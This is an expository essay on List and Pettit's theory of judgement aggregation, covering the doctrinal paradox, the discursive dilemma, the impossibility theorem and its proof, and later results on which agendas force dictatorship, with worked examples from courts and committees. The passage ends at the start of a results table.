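# List and Pettit's theory of judgement aggregation and the collective commitments of institutions

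## What it means for a group to make a judgement

Judgement aggregation is the study of how a group can form yes-or-no positions on a set of connected questions from its members' positions. Lawyers, economists, logicians and political theorists work on it, and much of the current work builds on *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They proved that no voting procedure with certain features of majority voting can guarantee a group consistent judgements, even if each member's judgements are consistent. Pettit, at first alone and later with List, also concluded that institutions, as groups with a lasting purpose, have to keep their own judgements consistent, and that in doing so they acquire commitments their members may not share.

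The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of a city council that must decide whether to build a bridge. The council votes on the bridge and also asks its members for their reasons, which concern the cost and the effects on the local economy and the environment. It ends up with a position on each of these. But one majority may have found the bridge affordable and a different majority may have found it harmless, and perhaps no single councillor holds all of the council's positions. This raises the questions of whose positions they are and what makes them fit together if the council counted the votes on each question separately. Company boards, courts and political parties face the same two questions.

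### Judgements, degrees of belief and preferences

List and Pettit model a judgement on an act of assent or dissent, which makes it "an on or off affair". A councillor either accepts that the bridge will run over budget or does not. She may also judge that an overrun is 70 per cent likely, since a probability can be part of what she accepts, but she cannot judge to degree 0.7 that there will be an overrun. That would be a degree of belief, or credence, and the pooling of credences is a separate subject with its own mathematics. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traced that subject to the 1960s and found that, with a few exceptions, researchers on each subject had worked without knowing of the other. A newer exception, *The Doctrinal Paradox in Deliberative Process and in Majority Voting* (Ferrari 2025), compares juries that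 vote yes or no with juries that pool their degrees of belief before voting.

The restriction to yes and no leaves out how confident members are, so a member who is barely persuaded casts the same vote as one who is certain. But it matches how institutions commit themselves. A court finds a defendant liable or not, and a committee awards a contract or withholds it.

In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager gave the standard account of how preferences differ from judgements. They imagine a parent who lets three children vote on whether to spend the evening at the cinema or playing miniature golf. The votes count because they are the children's wishes, and there is no further fact for the vote to get right. They also imagine three stewards at a horse race ruling on whether one jockey improperly cut off another. The organisers care about the stewards'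 votes as a means of finding out something that does not depend on the stewards. On this account, a preference expresses only what its holder wants, and the holder is the final authority on it. Two diners can prefer different foods without either being mistaken, but if one judges that meat is healthier and the other that fish is, at least one of them is wrong, and each has a reason to think again.

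The difference affects how far a group must consider the reasons behind its members' votes. In *The Many as One* (2004), Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro for its food. Jane thinks its food is worse but wants to go there because it is just around the corner. Lisa wants ribs. If the friends voted on their reasons, first agreeing that quality should decide and then voting on which restaurant has better food, they would choose ribs, although two of the three want the bistro. Nobody would accuse them of contradicting themselves if they went to the bistro anyway, because they owe one another only a fair count of their votes.

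List and Pettit distinguish preferences from judgements differently. For them, combining preferences concerns issues that a group can treat as independent, while combining judgements concerns issues that bear on one another. This distinction is about logical structure and leaves open whether there is a fact for the group to get right. It also makes the boundary between preferences and judgements less sharp than the examples of the children and the stewards suggest. Mongin observes that saying Bob prefers one long monthly meeting to several short ones means saying he judges the long meeting preferable, so a ranking of options is itself a set of logically connected judgements. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, a review of the field, List (2009) even allows that accepting a proposition could mean desiring that it be true, though he adopts the ordinary reading, on which it means believing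 the proposition.

This bears on institutions because so many of their positions concern values. Kornhauser and Sager argue that even if every value ultimately rests on an arbitrary choice, whether a further position follows from that choice is still a matter of judgement, which people who share the choice can get right or wrong. That is enough for requirements of consistency to apply. It is a good reply to a sceptic who says that a party's view of fair taxation is only a preference, and that preferences cannot contradict one another in the way that beliefs can.

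### The basic definitions

One of List and Pettit's examples is a promotions committee, simplified here to two criteria. Let p be the proposition that the candidate has enough experience, and q the proposition that the candidate will work well with colleagues. The committee must also judge the compound proposition "p and q", that the candidate meets both criteria. Its agenda is the set of propositions it must judge, together with their negations: p, not-p, q, not-q, "p and q", and not-"p and q".

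A member's judgement set consists of all the propositions on the agenda that she accepts. It is complete if she accepts either the proposition or its negation on every question. It is consistent if everything in it could be true together. It is deductively closed if it includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from what she accepts. For example, if she accepts p and accepts q but does not accept "p and q", which is also on the agenda, her judgement set is not deductively closed.

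Three yes-or-no questions allow eight complete judgement sets. Logic rules out four of them, such as yes to p, yes to q and no to "p and q", and leaves these:

| Judgement set | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | no |

Any logical connection works in the same way. Half a century before List and Pettit, the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud noted in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation* (1952) that connecting several questions logically means listing which combinations of yes and no answers are possible.

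A profile is the list of all the members' judgement sets, one for each person. If the committee has three members and each of them holds one of the four sets in the table, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles. An aggregation rule is a function that turns each profile into a collective judgement set. Majority voting is the familiar case. Write X for the agenda, n for the number of members and J₁, …, Jₙ for their judgement sets; then

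F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {r in X : more than n/2 of the sets J₁, …, Jₙ contain r}.

In words, the group accepts a proposition exactly when more than half of its members do. List gives several other examples. A supermajority rule raises the threshold, for example to two thirds or to all members. Under a dictatorship, the group's judgement set is always that of one fixed person. Under an "inverse dictatorship", the group accepts the negation of everything that one fixed person accepts. This still counts as an aggregation rule because the definition requires only that every profile have some output, not that the rule be fair or that the output be one of the four rows in the table. If the person whose judgements are negated holds set B, the committee rejects p but accepts "p and q".

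The collective set can also be incomplete. A committee of four that splits evenly over p has no majority for either p or not-p, so under majority voting it accepts neither. List and Pettit therefore distinguish not accepting p from judging that p is false. The two are equivalent only for a person or group whose judgement set is complete.

The word "consistent" has changed meaning in this literature. In 2002, List and Pettit called a set consistent if it never contained both a proposition and its negation. The set made up of p, q and not-"p and q" passes that test but fails closure, because it lacks "p and q", which follows from its members. List's review uses the stricter test given above, which requires that all the propositions can be true together, so the same set is inconsistent. Under the stricter test, any complete and consistent set is also closed. If such a set entails r, it cannot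 contain not-r, so it must contain r because it is complete.

Kornhauser and Sager had used "consistent" in a different sense, to mean that a court treats like cases alike. They maintain that a court will be consistent if each of its judges is. If every judge votes as before when the same kind of case returns, the court will reach the same result. This does not contradict what List and Pettit later proved, which concerns the fit between a group's judgements on different questions. Kornhauser and Sager call that fit "coherence", and they agree that judges who are each coherent can make up a court that is not.

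### Which groups have to do this

List and Pettit first consider groups that an outside authority has charged with deciding by stated criteria. Their examples include appointment and promotions committees, panels that award a prize or a contract, trusts bound by instructions, companies that must follow policies their shareholders have endorsed, public boards with a specific brief, and governments more or less tied to a party programme. Each group must judge whether the criteria are met as well as decide the final question, and its answers are supposed to be consistent with one another.

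Other groups are given no such list and can choose their own principles, as when a party drafts its programme, an association settles its constitution, a church gives a public account of itself or a learned academy seeks a voice in politics. List and Pettit argue that these groups will still want principles, because they have to answer to their members and to outsiders, and a string of ad hoc decisions is hard to defend to either. They support this with examples rather than evidence about how such bodies behave, and one can think of coalitions that get by for years on deals no common principle would justify. The claim is most persuasive for groups that must give reasons in public and weakest for groups like the three friends at dinner.

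Where the claim holds, the group wants its judgements to respond to what its members think and to form a rational set. This matters even if the group settles its questions at different times, since a decision already on record can bear on a question that comes up months later.

The demand for rationality may not make sense for a committee. Guilbaud wondered whether anyone could fairly accuse an assembly of contradicting itself. He pointed out that contradiction is a notion that belongs to a single person's reasoning, and he asked what sort of logic voting produces and whether it is the same as an individual's. List and Pettit answer, in effect, that people do accuse groups of contradicting themselves, and that groups that need to be believed must be able to answer the accusation.

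### How the theory arose

The theory's earliest precursor is the work of the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to Mongin, Condorcet already analysed this as an inconsistent set of propositions, and not merely as a defective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca, in 1921, with noticing similar problems, though historians only drew attention to them much later. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. Within about a year, Guilbaud extended Arrow's result beyond rankings. He considered rules that decide every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, and concluded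 that such a rule can preserve every possible logical connection only by giving all the power to one person. He offered only an "intuitive" proof, and *Guilbaud's Theorem* (Eckert and Monjardet, 2009) reconstructs his argument. Arrow praised Guilbaud's article in 1963, and an abridged English translation followed in 1966, but almost nobody took it up, and List and Pettit did not know of it.

The modern theory of judgement aggregation came out of law. In 1986, Kornhauser and Sager distinguished aggregating judgements from aggregating preferences. Near the end of their article, they describe a criminal appeal in which a court that votes on each ground separately upholds a conviction that two of its three judges would reverse. Kornhauser named this problem the doctrinal paradox in 1992, and the contract case that is now its standard illustration appeared in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and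 the Many* (1993). Many writers date the paradox to 1986. Mongin corrects them, but goes too far in saying that the 1986 article does not contain it at all, since the criminal appeal has the same structure.

In 2001 Pettit argued that the difficulty can arise wherever people reason together about connected questions, not only in courts, and he called it the discursive dilemma. The economist Geoffrey Brennan also wrote about the general problem that year. List and Pettit's paper then combined Arrow's method of stating conditions and asking whether any rule can meet them all with a logical treatment of propositions. Others soon strengthened the theorem. Mongin thinks the move to generality also lost something, because a court's legal doctrine determines which questions are the reasons and which is the verdict, and the general theory omits that distinction. In their book *Group Agency* (2011),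 List and Pettit connected the formal results to an account of when an organisation counts as an agent in its own right.

List and Pettit start from the fact that majority voting can give a group inconsistent judgements even when each member's judgements are consistent. Their theorem extends this problem to every rule that shares certain features with majority voting. These mathematical results show that consistency is not guaranteed under the stated conditions, though a group whose members largely agree may never run into the problem. List and Pettit then claim that a group with a purpose cannot tolerate inconsistency when it occurs, because the group must act on its judgements and defend them. This is a claim about organisations, which a proof cannot settle. Finally, they hold that such a group will keep its judgements consistent even against the votes of its members, and that the commitments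 it acquires in this way are its own. Someone could accept everything before that last claim and still say that only the members have commitments.

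## How consistent members can produce an inconsistent group

Kornhauser and Sager's contract case concerns a court of three judges. A plaintiff claims that the defendant broke a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it, and is not liable otherwise. Real contract law is more complicated. As Mongin explains, Kornhauser and Sager invented this case because the genuine ones were too intricate to show the conflict clearly. The judges agree about the law but not about the case:

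| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Under the law, a defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant did what it forbade. Judge A thinks the contract was valid but the defendant didn't do what it forbade. Judge B thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but the contract was never valid. Judge C thinks the contract was valid and the defendant did what it forbade. Applying the law correctly to their own findings, A and B conclude that the defendant is not liable, and C concludes that the defendant is. But if the court votes on each of the three questions, it finds by two votes to one that the contract was valid, that the defendant did what it forbade, and that the defendant is not liable. No single judge could hold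 all three positions without contradicting the law.

A court can avoid this by voting on fewer questions. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List) defines two ways to do so. Under the premise-based procedure, a group votes on each premise and derives its conclusion from the results. In this case, majorities accept both premises, the contract and the breach, so the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the conclusion and takes no position on the premises, so the defendant wins by two votes to one. The two procedures therefore produce opposite verdicts from the same judges with the same opinions.

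Both procedures are familiar outside the courts. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, compares a private ballot on a final decision with a meeting at which the chair takes a vote on each consideration and then announces what follows. Neither procedure by itself makes the group's positions contradictory, but a contradiction can arise when a group that has voted on the conclusion must also give its reasons and reports the majority view on each one.

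Pettit's own example is a company that its employees own. They must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable, and otherwise to refuse it. In the version that appears in Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three workers vote as follows:

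| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Under the premise-based procedure, the workers give up their pay rise although all of them think they should keep it. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they keep it, but as a group they would struggle to explain why, since most of them think the danger is serious, most think the guard would work and most think the loss is bearable.

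### Why the votes conflict

In the contract case, judges A and C form the majority for a valid contract, while judges B and C form the majority for a breach. Liability requires both findings, so only C, who belongs to both majorities, finds the defendant liable. According to List and Pettit, the general cause of such inconsistency is that a different majority supports each premise and only a minority of members belongs to both majorities.

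A group can be consistent even if a different majority accepts each premise. Suppose that in a court of five, one judge denies that the contract was valid and another denies that there was a breach. The other three accept both premises, so the court finds the defendant liable whether it votes on the premises or on the conclusion.

When a group passes two premises by majority vote, at least one member must accept both, and therefore the conclusion, because two majorities of the same group always overlap. With three premises, no one may belong to all three majorities, as is the case among the workers. Each worker is outvoted on only one premise, but that is enough for each of them to reject the sacrifice.

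When "and" joins the premises, the two procedures disagree only if the group would accept the conclusion by voting on the premises but reject it by voting directly. The reverse cannot happen, because a majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts every premise, so the group would reach the same conclusion by voting on the premises.

Joining the premises with "or" instead of "and" reverses the result. In a case that Pettit takes from Kornhauser and Sager, three judges must order a retrial if the trial court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. Judge A finds that the evidence was inadmissible but the confession was voluntary. Judge B finds the opposite, and judge C finds nothing wrong with either. Two of the three judges favour a retrial, but each ground for it fails by two votes to one. The appellant gets a retrial under the conclusion-based procedure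 but not under the premise-based one.

The retrial case has the same structure as the contract case, but its conclusion is negative. A judge refuses a retrial only if the evidence was admissible and the confession was voluntary. A majority accepts each proposition, but only judge C accepts both.

List gives an example that mirrors the workers' vote, but in which any one of three reasons is enough to justify a measure. Three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Each reason fails by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure would leave the habitat unprotected even though every legislator wants to protect it. Here it seems natural to pass the measure without giving a reason. The contract case is harder because a losing party can reasonably expect a court to explain its verdict.

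### Dropping a premise

A group whose votes conflict can accept the conclusion its premises imply, keep quiet about the premises, or keep its majority view on the conclusion and give up one of the premises. In the third case, the court could hold that the contract was valid and the defendant is not liable, and infer that there was no breach. Pettit says that legal writers ignored this third option as irrelevant to courts. That is understandable, since a court that settled its verdict first and then inferred the facts from it would be reasoning backwards.

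The workers are freer to do this. Since none of them thinks the sacrifice is worth making, they could reasonably conclude that they were wrong about one of the premises, perhaps about how well the guard would work. Rejecting any one premise would also overrule only the two workers who accepted it, whereas accepting the sacrifice would overrule all three.

The choice of what to give up matters more when the questions are moral. Take a constructed example, in which the three members of a hospital board consider contract workers whom an outside agency employs. They vote on three propositions:

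- p: We owe the contract workers a duty of care.
- p → q: If we owe them a duty of care, we must fund their health cover.
- q: We must fund their health cover.

| | p | p → q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Member 2 accepts the duty but thinks the hospital can fulfil it with safe equipment and proper training. Member 3 thinks the duty is the agency's, but agrees that the hospital would have to pay for health cover if it had the duty. Each position is consistent. The board, however, accepts that it has the duty and that the duty requires it to fund health cover, but denies that it must do so.

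The judges in the contract case all accepted the rule connecting the premises to the conclusion. Here the members disagree about that connection, and the problem still arises. It arises for questions of value and questions of fact. List uses the same pattern of votes for a government deciding whether it can afford a deficit and whether it should spend more on health. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, use it for experts judging whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain concentration and whether the Arctic Ocean will then be free of ice.

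The board can become consistent by funding the health cover, by denying that it has a duty of care, or by deciding that the duty does not extend to health cover. These options are equally consistent, but only the first would give the workers health cover. If the board votes on the questions one at a time and treats each result as binding, the order of the votes will determine which option it takes.

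### When majority voting is at risk

Majority voting can go wrong in this way only if the propositions on the agenda have a certain logical structure. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true together, but removing any one of them leaves a consistent set. As List states the condition, majorities can be inconsistent as soon as the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. Every case above has one:

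| Case | Minimally inconsistent set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | valid contract, breach, not liable | 3 |
| Pay sacrifice | serious danger, effective guard, bearable loss, no pay sacrifice | 4 |
| Retrial | admissible evidence, voluntary confession, retrial | 3 |
| Hospital board | p, p → q, not-q | 3 |

In the first three cases, the sets are inconsistent given the rule that everyone accepts. The contract set becomes consistent if any one proposition is removed. A valid contract and no liability are consistent if there was no breach, which is judge A's view. A breach and no liability are consistent if the contract was invalid, which is judge B's view. A valid contract and a breach are consistent if the defendant is liable, which is judge C's view. Each judge accepts a different two of the three propositions, so each proposition has two supporters.

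The same method produces an inconsistent majority from any minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. If three people each reject a different proposition and accept all the others, each person is consistent, because removing any one proposition makes the set consistent. But at least two of the three people accept each proposition, so the majority accepts the entire inconsistent set.

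Majority voting cannot make a group of consistent members inconsistent if no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda contains more than two propositions. Any inconsistency in the group's judgements would then include two propositions that cannot both be true. If a majority accepted each, at least one member would accept both and would be inconsistent too.

Some logically connected agendas are safe for this reason. Suppose the board votes only on whether to fund health cover for everyone who works at the hospital and whether to fund it for contract workers. The first proposal entails the second, so the board would contradict itself if it accepted the first and rejected the second. But this conflict involves only two propositions, and consistent members can never produce majorities for both. A larger inconsistent set is not always a problem either. The propositions "p and q", not-p and not-q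 form an inconsistent set of three, but the set is not minimal, because "p and q" already conflicts with not-p alone.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, prove that the condition is exact for every group size except two and four. In a group of two, a majority means both members, so the group accepts only what both accept and is always consistent. In a group of four, a majority means at least three, so any three propositions the group accepts have at most one opponent each. At least one member therefore accepts all three, and if the three were inconsistent, that member would be inconsistent too.

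Four people can still reach inconsistent majority judgements on a minimally inconsistent set of four propositions. If the three workers are joined by a fourth who accepts every premise and favours the sacrifice, each premise passes by three votes to one, but the sacrifice fails by three to one.

A similar problem affects groups that estimate quantities instead of voting yes or no. Dietrich and List imagine three experts forecasting a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. But the median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging doesn't help. The average estimates of the first two quantities imply a GDP of €3,090 billion, but the average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion.

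### A paradox or a dilemma

Kornhauser and Sager spoke of a paradox because two reasonable ways of counting the same judges' votes can produce opposite verdicts. Pettit renamed their "doctrinal paradox" the "discursive dilemma". He preferred "discursive" because any group that judges on the basis of reasons can face the problem, even a political party that votes on tax and on spending months apart. He preferred "dilemma" because the result is not strictly paradoxical. It stops being puzzling once one sees how the majorities overlap, but the group still has a hard choice to make.

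The lawyers Kornhauser and Sager also describe that choice differently from Pettit. For them, a court must choose between voting on the issues and voting on the case as a whole. They argued in 1993 that neither method is always better and that the judges should hold a "metavote" on which to use. Before the metavote, the judges would discuss, for example, whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more and how serious the consequences would be.

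Pettit holds that a group must choose between following its members' majority view on every question, which risks contradiction, and keeping its judgements consistent, which risks overruling a majority on some question. A group can keep its judgements consistent by using the premise-based procedure or by dropping a premise. In many votes, responsiveness to majority views and consistency do not conflict, but Pettit says a group cannot have both "for sure".

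Kornhauser and Sager later objected that wanting a group to reason like one person does not justify siding with its majority on the reasons, as Pettit does. In a case like the contract case, a group can follow its votes on the reasons or its votes on the outcome, but not both, so anyone who gives priority to the reasons needs a further argument. Pettit draws one from his theory of democracy. But the objection is right that consistency alone does not determine which judgements a group should keep, and Pettit's own point about dropping a premise supports it.

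Mongin insists that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are different problems. The paradox is a disagreement between two procedures, and it makes sense only if some propositions are premises and another is the conclusion. The dilemma is a contradiction within a single collective judgement set and does not require that division.

A group can have an inconsistent judgement set without a conflict between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion, and it can have that conflict without inconsistency. A court that votes only on liability has a consistent judgement set, even if voting on the premises would have led to the opposite verdict. Condorcet's circular majority preferences form an inconsistent set, although none of them is singled out as the conclusion.

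List and Pettit present the contract case as a discursive dilemma by treating the legal rule as one more proposition for the court to vote on. All three judges accept it, so the court accepts the rule and both premises but rejects the conclusion. Mongin doubts that this describes a court well, because it puts the law of contract to the same kind of vote as the question of whether this defendant breached this contract. The rule may also be closer to a command than to a proposition that could be true or false.

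Mongin also thinks that the lawyers' version covers an important situation that the general one obscures. Suppose the three judges sat separately, and a fourth judge must later decide what to learn from their decisions. The fourth judge has to choose between following their verdicts and following their findings on each issue, even though the three never voted as a group.

This criticism is strongest for courts and other bodies whose rules already settle which conclusions follow from which premises. It has much less force against the hospital board, whose members disagree about what a duty of care requires and so must also vote on that. Mongin also accepts that the general version made the later mathematics possible. Because that version treats every proposition alike, List and Pettit could ask whether any other voting rule would do better than majority voting.

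## The impossibility theorem, its proof and its stronger versions

Majority voting can make a group of consistent people inconsistent, but a group might hope to escape by counting votes differently, for example by requiring two thirds. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a whole family of rules has the same fault. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda contains two separate propositions p and q, the compound "p and q", and the negation of that compound. The promotions committee has an agenda of this kind. The theorem is:

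*No aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces collective judgement sets that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.*

List notes in his review of the field that the result is the same if the compound is "p or q" or "if p, then q".

### What the conditions require

Universal domain requires the rule to return a result for every profile in which each member's judgement set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. List and Pettit call this condition "scarcely contestable", because a rule that works only when members vote in a convenient pattern is not fully satisfactory. They admit that few real people have such orderly judgements. But this idealisation strengthens their theorem, since a rule that fails when members reason perfectly will not improve when some of them reason badly.

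Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if members swap judgement sets. The result may depend on the size of a majority, but not on who belongs to it. Giving the chair a casting vote or an expert's vote double weight breaks this condition.

Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence requires the result on each proposition to depend only on the votes on that proposition. Neutrality requires the rule to turn votes into results in the same way for every proposition, so that if the same members accept p as accept q, the group accepts both or neither. Suppose a jury convicts only if all twelve jurors vote to convict, and otherwise acquits. Its rule satisfies independence but not neutrality, because "guilty" needs twelve votes and "not guilty" needs one.

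List and Pettit present systematicity as somewhat more controversial than the other conditions, and call it demanding in a note. They defend it on the ground that it treats propositions even-handedly, as anonymity treats people. The analogy is weak, since requiring more votes for a proposition does not wrong it. Mongin thinks that systematicity has no normative standing and that its only merit is technical convenience. He also objects that it makes premises and conclusions interchangeable, although premises are reasons for conclusions and not the other way round.

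Many rules satisfy all three conditions, including majority voting, every higher threshold up to unanimity, and the rule on which the smaller side wins. Many other rules keep a group's judgements consistent. A promotions committee of three has 64 possible profiles, and for each of them a rule could return any of four complete and consistent judgement sets, which makes 4⁶⁴ consistent rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. According to the theorem, none of them is both anonymous and systematic.

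### The proof

List's proof first shows that, under an anonymous and systematic rule, the collective judgement on a proposition depends only on how many individuals accept it. It then gives a profile on which every such rule fails.

Suppose a rule satisfies the three conditions. By systematicity, the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. By anonymity, only the number of those members matters. If two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither.

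For a group of three, this leaves only 2⁴ = 16 rules, because a rule just has to specify, for each number of supporters from zero to three, whether the group accepts the proposition. Under majority voting, the group accepts a proposition with two or three supporters, and under the unanimity rule it accepts one only with three.

Now let the three members vote as follows:

| | p | q | p and q | not-"p and q" |
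|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Three propositions have exactly two supporters: p, q and not-"p and q". The group must accept all of them or none of them.

If it accepts all of them, it accepts p and q separately, so deductive closure requires it to accept "p and q". But it also accepts the negation of "p and q", so it is inconsistent.

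If the group accepts none of them, it does not accept not-"p and q", so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". Since "p and q" entails p, deductive closure requires it to accept p as well. But p is one of the propositions it does not accept.

So all 16 rules fail on this one profile, though not all in the same way. Majority voting makes the group accept an inconsistent set. The unanimity rule leaves the group with no judgements, because no proposition has three supporters. The rule that the smaller side wins makes the group accept "p and q" while denying both p and q.

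For a group of four, List adds a member who accepts p, q and "p and q":

| | p | q | p and q | not-"p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Member 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Supporters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The compound and its negation now have two supporters each. If the group accepts both, it is inconsistent, and if it accepts neither, it is incomplete.

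The same construction works for larger groups if every further even-numbered member accepts both p and q, and every further odd-numbered member rejects both. A group with an even number of members then splits equally over "p and q", as four members do. A group of just members 1 and 2 also splits equally. If the number of members n is odd, then p, q and not-"p and q" each have (n + 1)/2 supporters, such as three in a group of five, and the argument for three members applies without change.

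The case with an even number of members is much less interesting than the odd case. It relies only on a tie, and a tie over a single yes-or-no question is enough to defeat any rule that treats people alike and propositions alike. List and Pettit point out that their result is not merely about ties, because an odd number of members who each answer every question cannot tie. The proof of the odd case depends on the logical connection between the propositions.

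### Why counting heads fails

In a companion paper published in 2004, List and Pettit trace the difficulty to what a head count leaves out. Compare the court in the contract case with a second one, whose judges accept the same law but cannot apply it:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge D | yes | yes | no |
| Judge E | yes | yes | no |
| Judge F | no | no | yes |
| Yes votes | 2 | 2 | 1 |

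Every judge on this court contradicts the law, yet the totals are the same as in the contract case. A rule that uses only the totals must return the same result for both courts. An incoherent verdict is unsurprising from the second court, but the first court reaches it too, because the rule discards the information that its judges were consistent.

List and Pettit adapt this argument from the mathematician Donald Saari, who made it about rankings and concluded that no sensible rule should discard such information. They leave open whether to agree. One could instead keep the theorem's conditions and use the comparison to explain why the paradox surprises people. Saari's conclusion seems better for a court, which has the judges' full opinions and no good reason to ignore how each judge's findings fit together.

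If this diagnosis is right, the impossibility comes mainly from independence, which forbids a group to use the votes on one question when it settles another. Anonymity and neutrality should then be unnecessary for the result, and later theorems show to what extent they are.

### Doing without anonymity and neutrality

Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that anonymity can be replaced by the much weaker condition that no member is a dictator. On List and Pettit's original agenda, dictatorships are the only systematic rules that always give complete and consistent judgements. A member who has been on the winning side of every vote so far is not a dictator in this sense, because the group would have decided differently if enough of the others had voted differently.

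Neutrality is harder to remove. On the original agenda, a group that gives it up can still meet all the other conditions, as an example of Mongin's shows. Suppose the promotions committee votes on whether a candidate has enough experience (p), works well with colleagues (q), and meets both criteria (p and q). It accepts each proposition if every member does, and otherwise accepts the negation. All the members accept "p and q" exactly when all of them accept p and all of them accept q, so the committee's judgements are always consistent. The rule also gives every member the same power and decides each question from the votes on that question alone. It isn't neutral, because one member's vote is enough to reject a proposition but not to accept it.

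Independence by itself therefore leads to an impossibility result only on agendas whose propositions are more tightly connected. Pauly and van Hees described one class of such agendas, and the economist and philosopher Franz Dietrich described another in the same year. Dietrich's agendas contain every complete description of the case. For the promotions committee, the four descriptions would be that the candidate meets both criteria, only the first, only the second, or neither. Exactly one of them is true, but a committee that votes on each separately could accept none. On these agendas, the only independent rules that always give complete and consistent judgements are dictatorships and constant rules, which return the same judgement set whatever the members think.

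Unanimity preservation, which requires the group to accept any proposition that all its members accept, excludes the constant rules. With this condition added, the theorem no longer needs anonymity or neutrality. On a sufficiently connected agenda, requiring independence, unanimity preservation and the absence of a dictator is enough to produce the impossibility.

### Which agendas force a dictatorship

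In 2002, while studying voting rules that give nobody a reason to vote insincerely, the economists Nehring and Puppe found a way to specify exactly how connected an agenda must be. They and others later translated their results into the language of judgements. Dietrich and List (2007) and the mathematicians Dokow and Holzman (2010) proved further theorems of this type. The results use three properties of agendas.

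An agenda is *non-simple* if it contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. This property allows majority voting to produce inconsistent collective judgements.

An agenda is *even-number-negatable* if it contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates an even number of its members. The set of p, q and not-"p and q" is such a set. Negating its first two members gives not-p, not-q and not-"p and q", which can all be true together.

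Hardly any agendas lack this property, but those whose only connectives are "not" and "if and only if" do. For example, a group of three could judge p, q, "p if and only if q" and their negations by accepting each proposition that an odd number of members accept. This rule is strange, but it is anonymous and systematic, and its results are always complete and consistent. If the members' judgements on p and q are yes-yes, yes-no and no-yes, then p and q have two supporters each and the group rejects both. "p if and only if q" has one supporter, so the group accepts it, which is consistent with rejecting both p and q. List and Pettit's theorem therefore fails for "if and only if" when the group has an odd number of members.

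Nobody would adopt such a rule, because an extra vote for a proposition can defeat it. The monotonicity condition excludes such rules by requiring that if the group accepts a proposition and one more member comes to accept it, the group still accepts it.

The third property is *path-connectedness*. A proposition r conditionally entails a proposition s if r, together with other propositions on the agenda, entails s. These other propositions must be compatible with r and, separately, with not-s, so that they neither rule out r nor entail s by themselves. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other, including from each proposition to its own negation.

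Mongin uses the contract case to show what this involves. Suppose first that the judges vote on the legal rule as well as on the contract, the breach and the liability. "The contract was not valid" then leads to "the contract was valid" in two steps:

1. If the defendant is liable and the contract was not valid, the legal rule is false.
2. If the defendant is not liable and the legal rule is false, the contract was valid and there was a breach, since those are the only circumstances in which the rule would wrongly make the defendant liable.

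The steps use opposite helping propositions, which the definition allows. Similar chains connect all the other propositions, so the agenda is path-connected.

If the law is fixed and the judges vote only on the contract, the breach and the liability, chains still lead from positive findings to negative ones. For example, if the defendant is not liable, a valid contract entails that there was no breach. But no chain leads back from a negative finding to a positive one, so the agenda is not path-connected. The court can then use the same rule as the cautious promotions committee, making a positive finding only if all the judges agree. Whether a court votes on the law itself therefore determines whether independence and respect for unanimity leave it any rule other than a dictatorship.

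The main results are as follows. All of them assume universal domain and require the collective judgements to be complete and consistent.

| Agenda | Conditions on the rule | Rules that remain | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
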